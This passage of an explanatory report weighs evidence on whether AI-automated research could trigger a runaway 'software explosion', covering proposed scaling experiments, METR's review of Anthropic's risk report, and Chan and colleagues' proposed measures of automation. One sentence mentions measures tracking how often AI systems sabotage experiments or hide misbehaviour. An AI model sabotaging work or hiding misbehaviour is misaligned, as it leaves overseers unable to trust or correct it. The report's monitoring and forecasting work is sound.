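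A second proposal is to test new training methods at many scales. Researchers would train models of different sizes with and without each method and measure whether the saving in computing power persists as models grow. If it does, a laboratory can make progress with small experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 for σ is the more relevant one. If savings often disappear in large models, their estimate near zero is more relevant, and a software explosion looks much less likely. Only a few companies could run the largest tests, because checking a method at the scale of the leading models takes as much computing power as training one of them.

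A third experiment would separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Researchers would combine old and new data with old and new training methods, then measure how much computing power each combination needs to reach the same performance. The results would show how much of the growth in efficiency, the numerator of the returns ratio, comes from data and how much from algorithms. If a large share came from data that only people could produce, a software explosion would be less likely. The odds would fall much less if AI could generate the data itself, so the experiment should also compare human data with AI-generated data.

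None of these experiments directly measures β, the rate at which improvements get harder. One way to measure it would be to give identical agents the same budget to improve the methods of 2020 and then those of 2026. If the percentage gain is much smaller for the later methods, β is high. The agents would need to have no knowledge of anything discovered after 2020, which is difficult to arrange with models trained on recent text.

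One objection is that such experiments are less useful than studying the tasks AI would have to take over and asking what stops it. AI might need too many examples, or be unable to learn on the job. Studying these obstacles would better test the claim that a concept is missing, because an experiment on budgets could show high returns to today's kind of research without showing its limits.

### Naam's natural experiment

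Companies sometimes change one input for their own reasons, and outsiders can learn from the result. Economists call this a natural experiment. At the end of his October 2026 essay on AI agents, Naam makes predictions about a natural experiment in data that Anthropic had just released, and says what would change his mind.

A good test of Naam's claim that extra agents add speed more than ability would use the same model in groups of different sizes, give the smaller groups enough time to finish, and count how many of the hardest problems each group solves. If a much larger group solved many problems that a small one never could, the result would count against Naam's argument. If the small group caught up when given more time, his argument would hold, though the larger group might still speed up research considerably.

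Naam also cites figures from OpenAI that resemble a natural experiment. Token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens, near the bottom of his ladder of returns.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Chips limit the number of experiments whatever the agents do, and agents also write code and answer questions besides running experiments. Better thinking might improve the choice of experiments rather than increase their number. A count of experiments wouldn't measure that improvement, which TasteVal suggests could be large. The models also changed over the same period, so nobody can attribute the result to the number of tokens alone.

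### Measures of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Several concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. Others could help show whether the loop is getting stronger. The table lists five of these, each with an ordinary cause that could produce the same change.

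| Measure | Change that would suggest automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Falls faster each year | People found a better training method |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Rises as AI replaces staff | The company is preparing a larger model |
| Division of computing power between activities | More goes to running AI inside the company | Agents are doing work of little value |
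| Number of researchers and how their performance varies | Fewer people, with wider gaps between them | The company cut its budget |
| AI's part in major research decisions | AI helps set priorities and approve training runs | Staff are too rushed to question its advice |

Each measure has such weaknesses, so the 14 are most useful together. A falling headcount is weak evidence of automation by itself. But if the company also spends more on running agents, lets them approve training runs, and needs less computing power each year to reach the same score, automation is the obvious explanation.

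The last row of the table is especially relevant to the third premise. Both views are consistent with AI writing all the code while people choose every research direction. If AI also chose the directions well, that would count against the claim that only people can find a sequence of breakthroughs. To judge how well AI chooses, a company would have to wait for the projects to finish and compare them with projects that people chose.

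A related proposal is to compare people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If mixed teams do no better than AI alone, people no longer add anything on those tasks. Skilled participants are expensive, and results from different years are hard to compare because the participants differ. But such trials don't rely on what researchers say about their own productivity.

Surveys are easier to run but much less reliable. In METR's early 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers believed afterwards that the tools had cut their time by 20%, when the tools had added 19%. AI has improved too much since then for the slowdown to be evidence about present tools, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

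METR raised the same problem when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had surveyed staff about whether a model could automate research, and METR thought the answers were little evidence of the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended measures that would show changes earlier, and criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI speeds up research substantially before automating all of it.

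In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues also ask for figures on how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. With these figures, outsiders could estimate the returns ratio without guessing how much progress came from people and how much from chips.

### Why the evidence may come late

Much of the best evidence is inside the companies. According to Zvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, because the continuing acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are included. METR faced the same problem earlier as an outside reviewer. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests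 and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Chan and colleagues say that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI inside companies or don't specify what to report. Companies could send sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and governments could publish totals for the whole industry. But a total could hide runaway progress at one company, where a software explosion would probably begin.

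Tests also stop measuring progress well as models improve. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour upper limit of METR's test in May 2026. METR cautioned that results at that length were noisy. On LessWrong, *wunan's shortform* passes on a report that all of Anthropic's own tests of AI research skills were close to saturation, meaning that models were scoring near the maximum. A saturated test makes progress appear to slow, which a sceptic could mistake for diminishing returns.

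OpenAI has published data on how the perplexity of its models in initial training has improved over time, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It should remain useful for longer than exam scores because it can keep falling after a model has passed every exam. OpenAI asked other companies to publish their own data and proposed using the measure to pace AI development. It would help track one important stage of training, but it wouldn't capture gains from later training or better tools. Companies would also have to report how much computing power each model used, or outsiders couldn't tell whether gains came from better methods or more computing power.

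Progress could accelerate too suddenly for this evidence to be gathered in time. *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026) discusses a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research whose report warned of "strategic surprise". The accelerating version of Eth and Davidson's toy model, which reaches infinity after eight months, shows how little time there might be. After four doublings of efficiency, progress is only about three times as fast as at the start, a speedup that METR's wide interval for Anthropic's current pace would not rule out. By then 11 weeks remain, which is how long METR's study of Anthropic took.

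Real development would face delays that the toy model leaves out, but three model generations in a row could still arrive too late to be a useful warning. Generation times and the division of computing power can change before the resulting models appear, so they would give an earlier warning. They would also give more false alarms, because a company can shorten its release schedule for commercial reasons.

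### What should change each side's mind

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* lists four reasons Naam gave in September 2026 for doubting an explosion. One was that progress had not yet accelerated, and METR reported an acceleration less than six weeks later. Sceptics should drop that reason, but a single doubling does little to weaken the other three, which include diminishing returns.

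A sceptic should change their mind much more if several generations each raise the pace by at least as much per month as the one before, with little growth in computing power. This would be direct evidence that gains are growing faster than the difficulty. Repeats of Epoch's invention test are also relevant to sceptics who think AI lacks the necessary ideas. If models that don't know the answer match several human experts on the same budget, across a range of problems, the third premise loses its best current evidence.

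One test of whether to expect an explosion is what happens when machine labour grows much faster than other inputs. If λ is 0.6 and chips are not a bottleneck, ten times as much research labour should find improvements about four times as fast. If they come only 1.3 times as fast, the effective exponent is close to 0.1, whether because agents repeat one another's work or because they lack chips for experiments. The loop could then accelerate only if improvements hardly got harder to find. An explosion would also look less likely if methods that work in small models repeatedly fail in large ones, or if shorter generations bring proportionately smaller gains.

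The decline in the record from 2.0 to 1.5 to 1.2 is evidence against a runaway, provided that the generations were about equally long and computing power grew steadily. Speed would still be a concern, because a company with that record would be making 3.6 years of progress every year.
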